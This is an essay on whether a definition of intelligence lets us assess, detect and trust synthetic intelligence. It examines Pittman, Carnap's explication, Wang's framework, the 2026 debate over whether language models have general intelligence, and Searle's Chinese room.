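# Whether a Definition of Intelligence Lets Us Assess, Detect and Trust Synthetic Intelligence

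## Synthetic intelligence and what is asked of a definition

Synthetic intelligence is real intelligence that somebody has made, as opposed to a convincing imitation. People disagree about whether any exists yet, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. Settling the definition first might let us decide whether a machine is intelligent, design a test to find intelligence in machines we do not understand, and perhaps even work out whether to believe what such a machine tells us.

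Assessing, detecting and trusting synthetic intelligence are separate tasks, and a definition that lets us do the first may be no use for the other two. Assessment means deciding whether, or how far, something meets a definition. If a doctor is defined as someone with a medical degree and a licence to practise, anyone with a person's complete record can assess whether that person is a doctor. Detection means inferring from incomplete evidence whether something meets the definition. A patient in a waiting room sees only a certificate on the wall, which could be forged, so the patient can be wrong even when the definition is perfect. Even a patient who is certain that someone is a licensed doctor still has to decide whether to trust the doctor's advice. The definition helps with that decision only because we already know a fair amount about what medical schools teach and what licensing boards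 punish. We may have no such background knowledge about a new kind of machine.

### Made but real

The philosopher John Haugeland explained the idea of synthetic intelligence with diamonds in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. An imitation diamond, made of glass for instance, only looks like a diamond, whereas a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory. Rapaport (2022), a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, explains in *Will AI Succeed?* that the synthetic stone has the physical and chemical properties of a natural one and differs only in where it formed. He contrasts it with an artificial flower of paper or plastic, which looks like a flower but is not a living plant. People made both, so being made by people can't be what keeps the flower from being real. Rapaport therefore thinks "synthetic" is a more accurate word than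 "artificial" for what AI researchers are after, though he prefers "computational" to either.

The diamond analogy works because chemists have settled which properties make something a diamond, and place of origin is not among them. Nobody has done the same for intelligence, so the analogy defines "synthetic" but leaves open which machines, if any, deserve the word. People who accept the analogy can therefore reach opposite verdicts on AI. Haugeland and Rapaport both apply "synthetic" to what AI researchers are trying to build. Jason Pittman, a professor of cybersecurity at Capitol Technology University, uses the same analogy to condemn AI. His *What is Synthetic Intelligence?* (2018) describes voice assistants, self-driving cars and game characters as simulations of thinking, and calls for a different line of research that would produce real thinking.

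### Pittman's chain of claims

Pittman gave that account over the following weeks in a series of posts on the university's website, each a few hundred words long. The posts are written for a general reader and contain no experiments and little argument with other writers. They are still a useful starting point because they present in a few pages a whole chain of inference that philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists usually address one part at a time.

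Pittman (2018), in *What is intelligence?*, defines an organism as intelligent if it can learn, reason about what it has learned, and use learning and reasoning to solve problems. He adds that we can't observe intelligence directly and know it only through its expression, much as astronomers infer distant objects from the evidence around them. He identifies this expression as agency, which *Will Synthetic Intelligence Have Agency?* (2018) describes as an intent to interact with the world. *Will the Turing Test Detect Synthetic Intelligence?* (2018) proposes agency as what a detector should look for. *Can We Trust Synthetic Intelligence?* (2018) completes the argument by claiming that if a synthetic intelligence exhibits agency, we can believe the information it gives us.

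The definition's three conditions do not include agency, honesty or reliability, so any support for the last two links has to come from elsewhere.

Pittman also insists that he is asking whether intelligence is present, not how much of it there is. He warns twice that an IQ test is the wrong instrument, because it measures the amount of something the tester already assumes is there. The way psychologists compute IQ scores supports his point. As Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a score gives a person's distance from the average of human test-takers, so it has no zero point at which intelligence begins. Someone who can't take the test because of illiteracy or a communication difficulty gets no score, but it would be absurd to conclude that this person has no intelligence. Pittman gives the example that he can tell there is light outside his window without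 knowing its wavelength. Wavelength describes the kind of light rather than the amount, but the example would also work with brightness.

Detecting intelligence is not entirely separate from measuring it. A thermostat might record when its owner comes home, work out how long the house needs to warm up, and switch the boiler on in time. Loosely speaking, it has learned something, drawn a conclusion from it and solved a problem. Anyone who denies that the thermostat is intelligent has to say how much learning and reasoning would be enough, which is a question about amount. If intelligence comes in degrees, a test for its presence needs a threshold, and Pittman does not give one.

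A second distinction, between necessary and sufficient conditions, matters even more for judging whether machines are intelligent. A condition is necessary for a property if nothing can have the property without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it has the property. Being carbon is necessary for being a diamond but not sufficient, since graphite is also carbon. Showing that a machine is intelligent requires evidence that it meets a sufficient condition, and showing that it is not requires evidence that it fails a necessary one.

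Pittman writes that intelligence is present *when* an organism can do the three things, which reads like a sufficient condition. Yet he also excludes some things, machine learning above all, without showing that such systems fail to learn, reason or solve problems. He relies instead on separate claims that intelligence is not imitation and is not the result of computation. These may be further necessary conditions, in which case the three abilities were never sufficient, or they may follow from the three abilities, which would have to be shown. Pittman also treats plants as an existing, alternative form of intelligence, but if reasoning is necessary, this is in doubt, because it is far from obvious that a plant reasons about what it has learned.

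### What makes a working definition good

Whether the blog post's definition only has to capture roughly what people mean depends on what sort of definition it is. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a word, so a survey of speakers can show it to be wrong. A working definition prescribes a use for some purpose. It may depart from common usage, but it is a bad definition if it doesn't serve that purpose.

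Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, illustrates the difference with the term "AI". By the dictionary standard, AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That definition helps a journal reviewer decide whether a submission is within the journal's scope, but it is no use to a team deciding what to build, because AI researchers have been doing many incompatible things.

Wang and Chen both judge a working definition by a standard from Rudolf Carnap, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, rather than by whether it matches common usage. Carnap needed a standard in 1950 for the word "probability", which he found people used for two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. He called his solution explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact and useful one. According to the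 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap held that an explication cannot be correct or incorrect, only more or less satisfactory than another, because the old concept is too vague for the new one to match exactly.

The encyclopedia's modern example is the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. Astronomers needed a sharper concept because they had found more and more objects like Pluto, not because they had discovered that Pluto was never a planet.

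Carnap set four requirements for a good explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases. It should be exact, so that the rules for using it connect it with other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many general truths. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

These requirements can conflict, as Carnap shows with the word "fish". In everyday speech it used to cover almost any sea animal, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled *Piscis*, that excludes whales, dolphins and seals. Calling a whale a fish in the old sense was not a mistake, but zoologists could make many more general statements about the narrower group, and for their purposes this justified departing from everyday usage. By the same reasoning, a definition of intelligence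 may include plants that most people would leave out, or exclude machines that many would include, but the change must bring some benefit, as excluding whales did.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one is only "to change the subject" and does not solve a philosophical problem about the original concept. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once people speak more precisely.

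Carnap's answer is persuasive about Pluto, where little depends on the old meaning of "planet". It is less persuasive about intelligence, because people attach consequences to the old meaning and tend to carry them over to the new one. Suppose an engineer defines intelligence narrowly, shows that a machine meets the definition, and then relies on its advice because it is "intelligent". The engineer has shown only that the machine is intelligent in the narrow sense, but trusts it as if it were intelligent in the ordinary sense.

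### Classifying, comparing and measuring

Another of Carnap's schemes covers the logical form of Pittman's question about presence. It divides scientific concepts into classificatory ones, which sort things into classes (warm or not warm); comparative ones, which order them (warmer than); and quantitative ones, which assign numbers (25 degrees centigrade). Chen gives the matching series for intelligence: intelligent or not, more intelligent than, and IQ.

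A classificatory concept of intelligence lets us say that a machine is intelligent, but not whether next year's version is more so. A comparative concept lets us say that the new version is more intelligent than the old one, or than a crow, but not by how much. We can make these comparisons without calling the machine intelligent, just as we can call one stone warmer than another when both are freezing. A quantitative concept would let us say that the gap between two machines is twice the gap between two others, provided the scale supports that kind of arithmetic. We could also look for laws that connect intelligence with other things, such as the amount of computation used to build the machine.

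Carnap thought that concepts generally become more fruitful along this series. Temperature is the model case because it appears in so many physical laws. But he did not think that defining a concept numerically guaranteed it would be fruitful. He noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly by describing a test, looked for laws linking the scores to other things, found none, and dropped the concept.

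Pittman's definition is classificatory, and it does not automatically provide a way to compare degrees of intelligence. It lists three abilities without weighting them, so if one machine learns faster and another reasons better, the definition does not determine which is more intelligent. Anyone who wants to rank them has to add weights from outside the definition.

### Scoring Pittman's definition

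Wang points out that a definition meets each of Carnap's requirements to a degree, and that the useful judgements are mostly comparative, such as that one definition is more exact or simpler than another. Judged this way, Pittman's definition does well on some requirements and badly on others.

Pittman's definition, which names learning, reasoning and solving problems, stays close to ordinary use. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions, 18 of them from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources. Twelve of those 18 mention learning, nine mention reason or reasoning, and only three explicitly mention solving problems, though several others mention adapting to new situations, which is similar. A statement on intelligence signed by 52 experts includes all three abilities. Wang adds that any definition of intelligence must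 apply to an ordinary human being, or it is about something else, and must not rule out non-human intelligence. Pittman's definition meets both conditions if one reads "organism" loosely enough to include a machine.

Haugeland had doubts about how far the word "intelligence" can stretch from the human case, and John McCarthy's draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987) quotes them. His hunch was that "human chauvinism" is built into our concept of intelligence, and that if we escaped the prejudice "we wouldn't know what we were talking about". He allowed that the concept could still apply to all manner of creatures, but he worried about dropping the human pattern altogether. Pittman comes close to doing that when he recommends starting from plants. If Haugeland is right, calling a plant intelligent either means that it does something recognisably like what people do,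 or means very little.

The definition's main weakness is that it is inexact. Wang warns against defining intelligence through other vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking", without defining those first, and "reason" surely belongs on the list. Chen makes a similar complaint about the Cambridge Dictionary, whose definition depends on "understand" and "learn well". He also worries about words that change meaning between people and machines, such as "memory", which we can add to a computer. "Learn" may well be another, since a child who learns a route and a program whose developers adjust it with new data are not obviously doing the same thing. The thermostat meets Pittman's definition only if its verbs are read loosely, and Pittman doesn't say how to read them. The unexplained ban on imitation and computation makes the definition even less exact, because two people who agree on everything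 a machine can do may still disagree on whether it qualifies.

The definition is harder to score for fruitfulness because, as Chen says, only later science can show whether a concept was fruitful. Wang wants a working definition to guide builders on which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore. Pittman's does a little of this, since it gives builders three targets and makes a human body or human conversation optional. Chen looks instead for signs that a definition can be tested and that the results would hold outside the test. But the test Pittman proposes is for agency rather than learning, reasoning or problem solving, and in a follow-up, *Will Synthetic Intelligence Pass the Mark Test?* (2018), he repeats that the right instrument would measure agency and not intelligence. His definition has not yet shown much fruitfulness, since he does not use it for detection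 himself.

AI researchers tend to define intelligence differently. Of the eighteen definitions that Legg and Hutter took from them, half are about reaching goals and none mentions reasoning. The likely reason is that an engineer can usually check whether a system reached its goal, but people can dispute whether it reasoned along the way.

The definition does well on the remaining requirement, simplicity, because it names three familiar abilities in one sentence. But Carnap ranked simplicity last and thought it should decide only between concepts that do about equally well on the other requirements. The definition is also less simple than it looks if "not an imitation" and "not the result of computation" are part of it.

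Taken together, these scores place Pittman's definition closer to a good dictionary definition than to a working one. Whether that disqualifies it depends on how one combines the scores. Chen holds that a serious deficiency in any one of the four requirements makes a definition inadequate, and by that rule Pittman's fails because it is not exact enough. Wang asks only for the best available definition and lets each researcher weight the requirements, so someone who cares mostly about staying near the ordinary meaning could reasonably keep Pittman's. On either view, repairing the definition requires specifying what counts as learning, as reasoning and as a problem, and whether a machine that learns, reasons and solves problems can still be ruled out as an imitation.

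## How a definition yields a verdict on a synthetic system

The vagueness of Pittman's definition starts to matter when we apply it to a particular machine. To reach a verdict, we have to decide what the definition's words mean for a machine and gather evidence about the machine. Suppose a park bans vehicles and someone rides in on an electric scooter. Bystanders who know the rule and can see exactly what the scooter does may still disagree about whether the rider has broken it. More facts about the scooter won't help them, because they disagree about what "vehicle" means.

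### Does a language model learn?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Current models also use tools and carry out long tasks. To count as intelligent by Pittman's definition, a language model must be able to learn, reason about what it has learned, and use both abilities to solve problems.

Language models meet the problem-solving requirement fairly easily. Commenters in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, mention models that reached gold-medal standard on new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Models also appear to reason, since they write out intermediate steps, set subgoals, and go back when an approach fails. One commenter warns that the written steps may not faithfully record the underlying computation,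 but writing them does improve the answers.

Learning is harder to judge. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model, called parameters, to improve its output. Developers normally freeze these parameters before they release the model. If training counts as learning, the model has learned a great deal, but it did so before anyone started using it.

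Models also learn during use, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user invents a code, gives a few examples and asks for another, the model can often work out the rule and apply it. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model loses the rule when the conversation ends, unless the software around it saves notes. Someone who thinks that real learning has to last will say that a model with fixed parameters and no notes can't learn.

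Pittman's three conditions therefore give a yes if learning in training or within a conversation is enough, and a no if learning must both last and happen during use. His wording slightly favours learning during use, since he requires that an organism *can* learn, not just that it once did. But requiring lasting learning could exclude some people. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doesn't think such deficits show a lack of general intelligence. If he is right about the patients, lasting learning can't be a necessary condition.

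The answer also depends on what we count as part of the machine. The frozen parameters alone retain nothing new, but the parameters together with a file of notes do retain new information. So does the larger system in which a company gathers new data and trains the next version. Most people would say the next version is a different model, but a commenter on Leiter Reports argues that no natural boundary separates GPT-4 from GPT-5, and that we treat them as separate beings mostly because of how companies present them.

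A sorting program is much easier to judge. It follows a fixed procedure, had no training, and is no better at its thousandth list than at its first, so it does not meet Pittman's definition on any reading of "learn".

### The condition that excludes machine learning

Pittman reaches his verdict on AI without testing it against his three conditions of learning, reasoning and solving problems. He excludes machine learning, the family of methods that produces language models, by claiming separately that intelligence is not imitation and does not result from computation. These claims would exclude machine learning even if his three conditions were different.

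These added conditions may also exclude more than Pittman wants. If nothing that results from computation is intelligent, then no program can be a synthetic intelligence, however well it learns. Pittman may accept that, but he also writes that AI will fail to produce an intelligent mind "by definition", which means that no discovery about an AI system could change his verdict. To persuade someone who doesn't already agree, he would need a separate argument that AI systems only imitate intelligence.

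### Five ways to resemble a human

Pittman's three abilities concern what a system does, while his exclusion of computation concerns how it does it. Wang has a notation that keeps these apart. He describes any system, human or machine, by three sequences:

- $P = \langle p_0, \ldots, p_t \rangle$, the percepts, or everything the system takes in over a period;
- $S = \langle s_0, \ldots, s_t \rangle$, its internal states over the same period;
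- $A = \langle a_0, \ldots, a_t \rangle$, its actions.

For a chess player, the percepts $P$ include the opponent's moves, the internal states $S$ include the player's thoughts, and the actions $A$ are the player's moves. A human is then $H = \langle P_H, S_H, A_H \rangle$ and a computer is $C = \langle P_C, S_C, A_C \rangle$. Wang treats each working definition of intelligence as specifying how an intelligent computer must resemble a human, written $C \approx H$. He finds five main kinds of definition.

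- Structure: the inputs, internal states and outputs must all be similar, as in a detailed simulation of a brain. $P_C \approx P_H,\; S_C \approx S_H,\; A_C \approx A_H$.
- Behaviour: the inputs and outputs must be similar, whatever happens inside. $P_C \approx P_H,\; A_C \approx A_H$.
- Capability: the computer must at some moment solve a problem that a human can solve. For some moments $i$ and $j$, $p^C_i \approx p^H_j$ and $a^C_i \approx a^H_j$.
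- Function: the computer must get from problems to solutions in a similar way, for instance by reasoning or planning, though the problems may differ. $a^C_i = f_C(p^C_i),\; a^H_j = f_H(p^H_j),\; f_C \approx f_H$.
- Principle: the computer's whole experience must shape its whole behaviour in a similar way. $A_C = F_C(P_C),\; A_H = F_H(P_H),\; F_C \approx F_H$.

The function $f$ takes one problem and returns one solution, while $F$ takes everything a system has perceived and returns everything it has done, so $F$ can describe how a system changes with experience. For example, children in Lisbon and Osaka speak different languages because they heard different languages, but presumably the same principle turned their experience into speech.

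Wang sees a drawback in each kind of definition. Insisting on the brain's structure is like insisting that an aircraft fly the way a bird does. Insisting on human behaviour would exclude an intelligent extraterrestrial with a different body and history. A definition by capability needs a list of problems that require intelligence, and people tend to strike a problem off the list as soon as a computer solves it. Researchers who study functions one at a time find it hard to combine the results in one system. Intelligence may also be too messy to follow from any single principle, and critics call the search for one "physics envy".

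Wang published the scheme in 2019, before today's language models, but his formulas apply to them unchanged. The table compares a sorting program with a frozen language model that keeps no notes.

| What must resemble a human | Language model | Sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | No. It is an artificial neural network, but its states do not follow those of a brain. | No. |
| Behaviour | In written conversation, yes. Across everything a person perceives and does, no. | No. |
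| Capability | Yes, for a very wide range of problems. | Yes, for sorting and nothing else. |
| Function | Yes for using language and, judged by results, for reasoning. Doubtful for learning. | Only for putting things in order. |
| Principle | It depends on the principle, and on whether training counts as experience. | No. Experience never changes what it does. |

The language model's verdict changes from row to row, although every row describes the same machine. The sorting program gets a "yes" under capability because the formula requires only one problem on which the program's result matches a person's. Sorting a shuffled pack of cards is such a problem, since a person with the pack and a program with the same cards as a list will put them in the same order. Wang notes that most people don't think a sorting program is intelligent, so a definition by capability also has to specify which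 problems count and how many of them a system must solve.

Pittman defines intelligence mainly by function and adds problem solving as a capability. That is why the table's doubtful entry about learning is also the hard part of his definition.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang's own definition is of the principle kind. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that is certain to solve the problem. Resources are insufficient when the system can't run such a procedure, usually for lack of time.

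Wang turns this into three requirements. The system must be finite, so it has to ration its memory and processing. It must work in real time, which means new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value the longer they take. And it must be open to tasks nobody prepared it for. An emergency doctor works like this. Patients arrive unannounced, some have conditions the doctor has never seen, and many need treatment before all the test results are back.

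Wang uses "adaptation" to mean using past experience to deal with new situations. It has to happen within the lifetime of one system, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. It doesn't have to succeed, because a reasonable adjustment may make things worse if the world changes abruptly. The opposite of intelligence, on this definition, is an ability that never changes, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers.

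A sorting program has this kind of fixed ability. A language model accepts almost any request anyone can put into words, and has no guaranteed procedure for most of them. But whether it adapts within its lifetime depends on whether that lifetime starts at training or at release. So Wang's definition is more exact than Pittman's but leaves the same question about learning open.

Like Pittman, Wang contrasts intelligence with computation, but he also defines computation as carrying out a predetermined procedure that turns each input into its output and can be repeated exactly. A computer can therefore be intelligent even if each small step it takes follows an algorithm, as long as it combines the steps afresh for each problem based on its experience.

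Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, replies that the contrast with computation is wrong even in this form, because AI researchers have always used heuristics. He defines these as algorithms for a different problem whose solutions are good enough for the original one. For example, a delivery company that has no time to calculate the shortest route through 200 addresses can use a program that always sends the driver to the nearest remaining address. The program copes with a shortage of time by following an algorithm exactly. Rapaport is right that coping with scarce resources can itself be computation. But the delivery program would still fail Wang's definition, because it plans routes the same way every day and so doesn't adapt.

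Rapaport also complains that Wang defines intelligence and neglects the word "artificial". Some philosophers, notably John Searle, have argued on biological grounds that an artificial system can't be intelligent, and a definition of intelligence that ignores how a system came about doesn't address their argument. Rapaport instead defines AI as computational cognition, the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out, where cognition includes belief, emotion, learning, memory, perception and reasoning. This describes a field of research well, but it doesn't settle whether any particular machine is intelligent.

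*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another reply to Wang in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. The case for this is stronger now than it was then. By Wang's definition, a system that constantly adjusts to its experience but never gets anything right could be intelligent, while a frozen model that solves hard problems in dozens of fields might not be, and few people would use the word that way.

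### The argument that AI already has general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a much-discussed commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models have general intelligence, based almost entirely on success at tasks. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Others had already made similar claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

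Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require sufficient breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They set no exact threshold for "sufficient" and rely on clear cases. According to the passages quoted on Daily Nous, humans are clearly generally intelligent and a pocket calculator clearly isn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

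In the University of California's account of their argument, Johnson says that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. They argue that it does not require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, or goals of one's own, since the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when consulted. They also discount the vast amount of text that a model needs in training, because a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. They judge a system by the ability it ends up with, so a frozen model can qualify.

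Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation good enough for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in writing. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is superhuman performance, which includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that language models have reached the lower two tiers, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

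We may be entitled to ask for less evidence from people, though. The philosopher Tim Maudlin points out on Daily Nous that knowing a human's answers come from a human brain is itself evidence. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) adds that we know language models produce their answers by a statistical process for predicting text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. Vannacci's point is weaker than Maudlin's, because we can know what a training process optimises without knowing what the trained model does. Bergen, one of the four, says in Johnson's account that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged. An explanation in terms of prediction could also be compatible with intelligence, just as an explanation in terms of neurons is.

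The conclusion is also conditional. Chen told Johnson that language models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that humans do. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by any standard that isn't relative to humans, since ordinary computers beat him easily. They argue that we think we are general because we can't see what we are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of each. This dispute barely weakens Chen and colleagues' case,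 because they need only show that a model's abilities are about as broad as a person's. If that breadth doesn't count as "general", neither the person nor the model has general intelligence.

### Objections to the definition

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the definition itself is circular and too broad, and that it misses the essence of intelligence.

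The charge of circularity is that "cognitive tasks" often just means tasks that require intelligence. The list of domains mostly solves this problem, because we can recognise mathematics or language without first defining intelligence. But the list doesn't settle which other tasks belong on it. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that humans also control their own movements, which may well be a cognitive ability, but Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, they need a reason to leave movement out, and they can't say it isn't cognitive until they have explained what "cognitive" means. The circularity therefore still matters for borderline abilities, some of which could change the verdict.

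To illustrate the charge that the definition is too broad, Feser describes a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that his find is gold. The find may be pyrite, which is also yellow. Feser says that a mere simulation of intelligence could likewise meet the definition, so meeting it proves nothing to someone who suspects a simulation. This is a fair complaint about how persuasive the argument is, but it less clearly shows a fault in the definition. Chemists can say what gold has and pyrite lacks, while nobody has an equally agreed account of what a perfect simulation of intelligence would lack.

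Feser's remaining objection is that mathematics, language and science are only effects of intelligence. Similarly, water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but heavy water is too, and neither property makes something water. Feser thinks the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He argues for this distinction by noting that immaturity or brain damage can stop an intelligent being from doing mathematics. As a commenter on his blog points out, they can also stop someone from reasoning logically, so this doesn't show which ability is the essence. Someone who follows Carnap wouldn't look for an essence anyway.

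We also have to interpret Feser's definition before we can apply it. If forming a concept means applying it correctly to new cases and using it in arguments, language models form concepts. If it means grasping a meaning, then according to Feser they don't, because algorithms respond only to the physical form of symbols. His verdict, like Pittman's, therefore depends on a claim about computers as well as on his definition.

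In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of claiming that AGI has arrived by redefining the term. They say AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with high scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems. They think companies have an incentive to encourage the change, and that developers can train a system to score well on a benchmark without making it better at unfamiliar work.

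Researchers were comparing machines with the range of human abilities long before AGI became a common term. In a 1976 passage that Wang quotes, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote that by general intelligent action they meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". They also required behaviour that adapts to the demands of the environment "in any real situation", which is closer to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues have in mind. The charge is stronger as a warning about what people will infer. The philosopher P. D. Magnus notes in the blog post *Turing cycles* that many people use AGI to mean superintelligence, or imagine something like C-3PO from *Star Wars*. A reader who hears that AGI has arrived may expect much more than Chen and colleagues have argued for.

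### What machines could not do in early 2026

Critics of the argument also listed things that language models couldn't do. One commenter on Leiter Reports saw no evidence that they could produce original proofs, although the models that reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad had to write proofs for new problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of those problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, and the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. The researchers behind one set of solutions conceded, in a passage quoted on Leiter Reports, that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions. This limits what those solutions prove, but it doesn't show that harder problems are out of reach. Human mathematicians also recombine existing ideas, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues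 give no test for when a recombination counts as new.

They also wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend heavily on human help. A commenter on Leiter Reports agreed that models lose focus when a task runs too long, but added that "too long" usually meant several hours of work. This limit is a matter of degree and can change with each new model. Another commenter cited scores of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, as a sign of how far models had to go. The reply was that these results were out of date because a new generation of models had appeared since. A low score is therefore little guide to how later models will perform.

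High scores are a weaker answer to doubts about reliability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests they weren't relying on it, but became unstable after minor changes to the test. They also describe a study in which models often classified the reliability of news sources as people did, but stayed confident when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, while people tended to hold back. These studies date from 2025, so newer models may do better. But it is hard to give a single verdict on a system that is excellent at some things and erratic at others.

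### When definitions disagree

Magnus thinks we shouldn't expect a single verdict on whether AI has human-level intelligence. He calls such intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a useful definition. A decathlon also tests a collection of different abilities, and it produces a winner because its organisers have agreed how to combine the ten events. Intelligence has no agreed scoring rule. A definition might require human-level performance in most abilities, in every ability, or in a weighted average of them, and these rules can give different verdicts on the same system.

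In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tests a typical claim against five families of definition to work out how far the results diverge. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

Definitions based on performance can support the claim if one accepts that the chosen tasks are broad enough. Definitions based on economic effect, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, require a system to do most economically valuable work better than humans, and there was too little evidence on jobs for a verdict. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which grades systems by both performance and generality, put the models it assessed at "Emerging", below the level that best matches what most people mean by AGI. A definition drawn from human psychometrics requires a system to match a well-educated adult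 across ten areas of ability, and the models failed because they were very weak at storing long-term memories. The last family defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Its best-known test consists of puzzles that people find easy, and the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private set. Aguilera Briones adds a sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, and people who hold it decline to give a verdict.

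The performance and psychometric definitions can both use a well-educated adult as the standard and still disagree. Someone who beats the average adult in seven decathlon events but can't pole-vault has outperformed that adult at many sports without matching them in every one. The original claim sounds demanding because it mentions the educated adult, but it counts only the tasks at which the machine does better.

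The efficiency definition again raises the question of whether a system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, a distinction Goldfeder and colleagues use in part to sort definitions of AGI. A frozen model with a vast store of skills does well if it only has to do tasks. If it has to learn them, we need to know how quickly it picks up a skill it doesn't have, and its existing skills may be poor evidence of that.

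Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, scored them and ran the comparison alone, and acknowledges that independent reviewers might score them differently. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so newer models could turn some of the negative verdicts positive, but they won't necessarily end the disagreement. All five families would give the same verdict on a system that was at least as good as an educated adult at everything, including learning and paid work, and they already do for a sorting program. Their verdicts differ on systems that excel at some things and do poorly at others. Aguilera Briones argues that a claim that such a system is AGI can't be judged in public until the person making it specifies the definition, the human comparison group, the tasks, and who decides whether the system has passed.

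## Whether a definition can tell intelligence from imitation

Two people can agree on a definition, a comparison group and a set of tasks, watch a machine pass every task, and still disagree about whether it is intelligent or only a very good copy. A behavioural definition can't settle this disagreement because it covers only a system's inputs and outputs, so anyone applying it must classify a perfect copy the same way as the original. Two well-known thought experiments are meant to show that this classification can be wrong.

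### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions about them, or that the symbols he returns are answers. Eventually the rules and his use of them become so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To a reader outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

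Searle argues against a view he calls strong AI, which holds that running the right program is enough to have a mind. In the room he runs the program and understands nothing, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough. He accepts that a machine could think. He says that people are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too.

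The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

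A defender can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbols follow which. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives good answers, and that whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

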